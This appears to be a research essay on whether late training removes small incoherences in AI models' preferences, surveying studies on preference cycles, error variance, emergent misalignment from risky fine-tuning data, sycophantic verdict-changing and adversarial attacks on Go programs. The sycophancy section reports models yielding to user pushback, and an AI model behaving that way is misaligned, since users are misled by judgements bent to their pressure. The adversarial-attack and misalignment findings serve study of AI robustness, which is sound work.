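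The safe answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. This turn appeared in the first phase but not in the later ones.

Rao and colleagues showed that an incidental feature of the training data, the length of the answers, can determine how a model behaves on questions it was never trained on. A loss curve for financial advice would not show this effect. They used one model family and mainly one kind of advice, so their results don't disprove the link between loss and misalignment.

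## Whether late change would remove small departures from coherent choice

Networks of every size can change late in training, but the change can leave an error in place or even create one. Late change alone therefore doesn't show that small incoherences disappear, which the objection to weak selection requires. Whether a particular incoherence disappears depends on how much training loss it causes and on whether the network would need larger or smaller weights without it.

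### Four kinds of incoherence

Suppose a model recommends one of two flights, and its choices are sometimes circular: it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It might overvalue whichever flight is listed first, in pairs that are common in training. It might have circular preferences among night flights because no training example compares them. It might have memorised a few odd exceptions to an otherwise sensible ranking. Or it might follow a quick rule that works for most pairs but produces circular choices when the flights are about equally good.

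| Incoherence | Effect of the loss gradient | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Costs loss on common inputs | Removes it | Speeds up the removal or opposes it |
| Costs nothing on the training data | None | Depends on the weights involved |
| Consists of stored exceptions | Removes exceptions that cause training errors and keeps those that fit the data | Removes it |
| Follows from a simple rule | Removes it if the errors are frequent enough | Preserves it |

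When an incoherence raises the loss, training reduces it, and Adam can amplify the gradient if it is weak, but noise from random batches leaves a small remainder. An incoherence that doesn't affect the loss has no gradient for Adam to amplify, and the noise can make it grow or shrink. Learning about other things can also change an incoherence by accident, because most weights take part in many computations.

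The four descriptions can overlap. Both a stored exception and a simple rule may cause errors every day or never. So an experiment has to measure separately how much each one raises the loss and how much it adds to the norm.

### A consistent scale with a few exceptions

Suppose an agent ranks ten options by value, from 1 to 10, and picks the more valuable of any two. It has also memorised one exception: when choosing between options 4 and 7, it adds a bonus of 5 to option 4 and so picks it.

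The agent picks 4 over 7 but still picks 7 over 6 and 6 over 4, so these three choices form a circle. It also picks 7 over 5 and 5 over 4, which forms a second circle with the same choice of 4 over 7. The other 118 possible sets of three options contain no circle.

Suppose a single weight stores the bonus and no training example compares options 4 and 7. Other comparisons in the training data keep the ten values in place. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and weight decay λ of 0.01, the bonus shrinks from 5 to 3 in about 51,000 steps, while the training loss stays flat. Below 3, the bonus no longer outweighs the difference in value, and both circles disappear at once. Simplification makes this agent more coherent, much as it makes a grokking network more accurate.

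The result would be different if the exception fitted the training data. If the people who supplied the data chose option 4 over option 7, the exception lowers the training loss, and the loss gradient maintains it. Language models learn from text by people who disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves, so an incoherent answer may be the best prediction of the text.

*Incoherent Values?* provides some evidence for this. It tested models on twelve categories of value. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' preferences followed the right order in 68% of tests about life and species, but in only 40% of those about religion and 38% of those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. If so, those incoherences are not deviations from the pretraining objective, and stronger selection on the same text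 would keep them.

### A cheap rule that goes in circles

Now imagine an agent that compares cars by counting. It picks whichever car is better on more features.

| Car | Speed | Comfort | Economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose an agent choosing between two cars picks the one that wins on more features. Car A beats B on speed and economy, B beats C on speed and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and economy, so the agent's choices are circular. If a car's true value is the total of its feature scores, all three cars are equally good and the agent loses nothing. Raising B's comfort score to 3.1 makes B the best car, but the agent still picks A over B and loses 0.1. The agent always chooses correctly when one car is better on every feature.

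Suppose the network already works out which car is better on each feature, because other tasks need that information. Counting the wins then takes few extra weights. Adding up the ratings would require a common scale for speed, comfort and economy. If this adds 2 to the sum of squared weights, the extra penalty at λ = 0.01 is 0.01.

If one training example in 1,000 offers a close choice that the rule gets wrong by 0.1, correcting the rule lowers the average loss by only 0.0001. Weight decay therefore preserves the circular preferences. A network that started out adding up the ratings would tend to fall back on counting, as networks did in the ungrokking experiments. Adding up the ratings would have the lower total loss only if more than 10% of the training examples were close choices like this one.

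Each feature alone ranks the cars consistently, but combining the three rankings produces the circle. Voters with consistent preferences can produce circular majorities in the same way, a problem Condorcet formalised as the voting paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that many circles in language models have a similar origin. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

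The researchers tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single noisy one. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across models. The researchers do not claim to have found separate rankings inside the networks. But if circles come from combining rankings that each have support in the training text, removing a list of exceptions would not eliminate the circles.

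### A planted-deviation experiment

Researchers could distinguish these cases by planting a fault in a network and controlling how much harm it does. They would first train a small network to choose the more valuable of two items with known values until its loss levels off. They would then plant the fault and continue training on correct answers.

The fault would come in two versions that reverse the same number of choices. In one, the reversed pairs are scattered at random, so the network has to store them individually. In the other, they follow from a short rule such as counting wins. To check whether each version requires a larger norm, the researchers could train separate networks with and without it and compare the norms needed for equally large scores, as Varma and colleagues did for memorising and generalising networks.

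They would vary the cost in loss by changing how often the affected pairs appear in training. The valley model from earlier gives rough predictions. Here the curvature is 1 on each affected example and 0 on the rest, with η = 0.001, plain gradient descent and no noise:

| Training examples that expose the fault | Time to shrink a stored exception to 37%, no weight decay | The same, with λ = 0.01 | Share of a simple-rule fault left in the end, with λ = 0.01 |
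|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 steps | 9,100 steps | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million steps | 91,000 steps | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million steps | 100,000 steps | 99.9% |
| None | Never | 100,000 steps | 100% |

If late change mostly purges faults, any fault that some training example exposes should shrink even without weight decay, and a fault exposed a tenth as often should take about ten times as long to shrink. If late change mostly simplifies the network, the rarely exposed exceptions should persist without weight decay. With it, the rule of thumb should survive, and should return after researchers remove it.

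If selection against a fault is weak, longer training should shrink the fault only to a limit. If each gradient contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fault eventually fluctuates by a typical distance of 0.007 when one example in ten exposes it, but 0.7 when one in 100,000 does. At the lower rate, a planted fault of size 1 would be hard to tell from noise. Larger batches should reduce the fluctuation. If they don't, something other than sampling noise is preserving the fault.

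A planted fault may be easier to remove than one the network learned, because other computations do not depend on it. The researchers should therefore also train some networks with the fault present from the start.

### Preferences in larger and smaller models

The best-known evidence that language models become coherent compares models of different sizes. *Utility Engineering* had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The largest models had circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

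This is strong evidence against the idea that the models' preferences are arbitrary, but it hardly tests for small errors. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will usually differ a lot in value, and a slight bias cannot reverse a choice between very unequal options. A model could still pass if most of its choices between options of similar value formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

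The seven-step ladders in *Incoherent Values?* come nearer to such close choices. The model compares every version of an outcome with the same unrelated outcomes, and it passes a test if a better version is never less likely to win. The researchers tried three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
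| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest of the three was not the most consistent. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one at least 95% of the time. Their choices were inconsistent when they compared the versions with something else.

In other tests, irrelevant details still affected the choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compared how five models ranked moral principles at six levels of severity. Presenting the same choices in reverse order changed the ranking, or which consistency rules it broke, in 26 of the 30 cases. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found a significant link between the intensity of a scenario and the model's choice in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario type. That result is weaker evidence of incoherence, because a model that always makes the same choice would also show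 no link.

A model's preferences may also have little influence on what it does, even when its answers about them are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly as a reward for good work. They conclude that coherent choices on a questionnaire are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

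None of these comparisons shows what late training does. A larger model may have been more coherent from early on, rather than becoming more coherent during a plateau. Models also differ in their data and their training after pretraining. Researchers have to follow the same model through training to learn whether incoherences disappear late.

### How much error is inconsistent

A separate line of research measures how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it systematic. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it is inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the inconsistent share "error-incoherence":

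error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question from several models, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The inconsistent share of errors rose with the length of the model's reasoning. This held even among answers to the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The inconsistent share of their errors was smaller on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

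Inconsistency can account for nearly all of a model's error even when the total error is tiny. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The critique also points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Another online essay, *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, argues that people talked past each other about the study because "coherence" has several meanings and the researchers measured only one.

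Error-incoherence is different from incoherent choice. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time has no variance, so these circular preferences add nothing to its error-incoherence. A model with one consistent utility function can still have high error-incoherence if it makes some random mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers cuts the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging would not remove circular preferences that appear every time.

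In their most relevant experiment, which was artificial, they trained transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. When the transformers ran on their own, larger ones came closer to the lowest point, but systematic error shrank much faster with size than inconsistent error did. Training had used only the optimizer's paths. Once a transformer strays from those paths, its next step starts from a position that training may never have covered, so mistakes there may not have increased the training loss. Hägele and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave the mechanism open.

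### Following one model through training

The most direct evidence comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), which followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions, 504 of them from pretraining. Huang and Cai gave each version a short moral story with a verdict already written in the assistant's name. A user then disagreed, asked "Are you sure?" or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Changing a verdict because somebody questions it is a fault similar to a circular preference, since the judgement depends on something other than the case.

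If late training steadily removed such faults, yielding should decline as training goes on. But yielding showed no sustained trend across 53 saved versions of K2-Horizon 3.7B or over the pretraining of Apertus 8B. In Apertus, a user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by between 8 and 26 percentage points throughout pretraining.

The large changes came with new kinds of data. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of disagreement rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when training began to include instructions. In Apertus, it rose from 10 to 27 points when the model learned from example conversations. Across 29 models, training between the end of pretraining and release increased yielding in some and reduced it in others, with a median change of 11 points.

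The stories on which a model yielded also changed. In most models this pattern had not settled by the end of pretraining, and it was a poor guide to where the released model would yield. A network can therefore keep changing where a fault appears without removing it. Yielding of this kind rarely raises the loss on ordinary text, so its persistence is to be expected. The result doesn't show whether training would remove an incoherence that raised the loss slightly.

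Random differences between training runs also suggest weak selection. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports scores for an OLMo model fine-tuned on one dataset with three random seeds. The framing effect, which measures how much a question's wording changes the answer, was 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. The model's bias in favour of its own group was 0.04, 0.35 and 0.02. Strong selection against these biases should have brought the runs closer together. With only three runs, some of the spread may be measurement error.

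Some training does make models much more coherent. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that maximises its expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. The order of the options also had almost no effect on reasoning models' choices.

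Training for mathematical reasoning seemed to account for the improvement. When the researchers compared successive stages of Olmo 3, they saw no systematic effect from preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so they suggest that the earlier stage of learning from examples was responsible. They used only three basic pairs of gambles, but the most likely cause of the improvement is still training on new material rather than longer training on the same plateau.

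*Incoherent Values?* reports an even larger contrast, with GLM-4.5 passing 10.1% of the ladder tests after pretraining alone and 79.5% after further training, without reasoning. Part of that gap may come from the test. The researchers scored the pretrained model by its probabilities, which can show tiny dips, but counted 20 choices per comparison for the finished model. A model that gives the same answer at every step of a ladder also passes. The pretrained model's scores followed a rising curve about as closely as the finished model's.

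### Faults that survive in superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go show that a serious fault can survive strong selection pressure. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker did not play Go well, but it led KataGo into blunders that a human amateur would avoid.

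KataGo learns by playing against itself. If neither side sets this kind of trap, a player that would fall for it is not penalized in training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play causes the weakness, partly because a program with a different type of network had it too.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the attack, so that the fault would lose games during training. The developer later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The program learned to beat the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that won most of their games against versions from December 2023 and May 2024, often with a variation on the same trap.

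A program then went through nine rounds of attack and defence, playing 18% of its training games against the current attacker. It lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, beat it 81% of the time at one playing strength.

Purging worked on the faults that training exposed, even when the relevant games were a small share of the total. The result was closer to a list of patches than to a general understanding of the trap. Although these are errors of play rather than preference, training a model on known circular choices might likewise remove those and leave others that an opponent could find. A fault that comes up once in 100,000 ordinary choices can come up in every game against someone who is looking for it.

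### Does selection favour coherent choosers?

People who expect advanced AI to become coherent can point to causes other than changes late in a single training run. Grace describes some of these pressures. Developers can also train for consistency directly, and *Incoherent Values?* proposes using its tests as a source of reward. Someone could also place a less coherent model inside a program that lists possible plans, scores each one and carries out the best.

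The strongest reason to expect late change to remove small departures is that one mechanism can correct many faults. In the car example, a common scale added 0.01 to the penalty and reduced training loss by only 0.0001. If the same scale also corrected 200 other rules of thumb, with the same reduction for each, it would lower the loss by about 0.02, which is more than it adds to the penalty. Weight decay would then favour the coherent network over one with 200 separate corrections. The gains from step-by-step reasoning fit this idea, because a general habit of checking can help with choices that never appeared in training.

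Others expect trained systems to remain collections of context-dependent habits. Training reinforces whatever worked in the situations it covered, and those habits need not fit a single utility function. Many humans would refuse to become maximisers of one simple goal. A system whose values vary with context might also refuse, because it would lose some of what it currently values.

Hägele and colleagues also give a geometric argument that behaviours optimising one fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all the ways a system could behave over time. But how rare a behaviour is among all possible networks matters less than whether the training data and the regularizer favour it. Networks that add correctly are also a vanishingly small fraction of possible networks, and training still finds good approximations to them.

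So far, reasoning has helped least where models are least coherent. Switching it on raised the standard GPT-5.4's pass rate from 56% to 90% on tests about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on tests about religion. This suggests that reasoning is not a general fix for incoherence, because a general fix should have helped most where there was most to correct. A model can use reasoning to correct a slip when it already has a settled ranking to consult. If it has several conflicting rankings, it first has to give one up, and a demand for consistency doesn't determine which.
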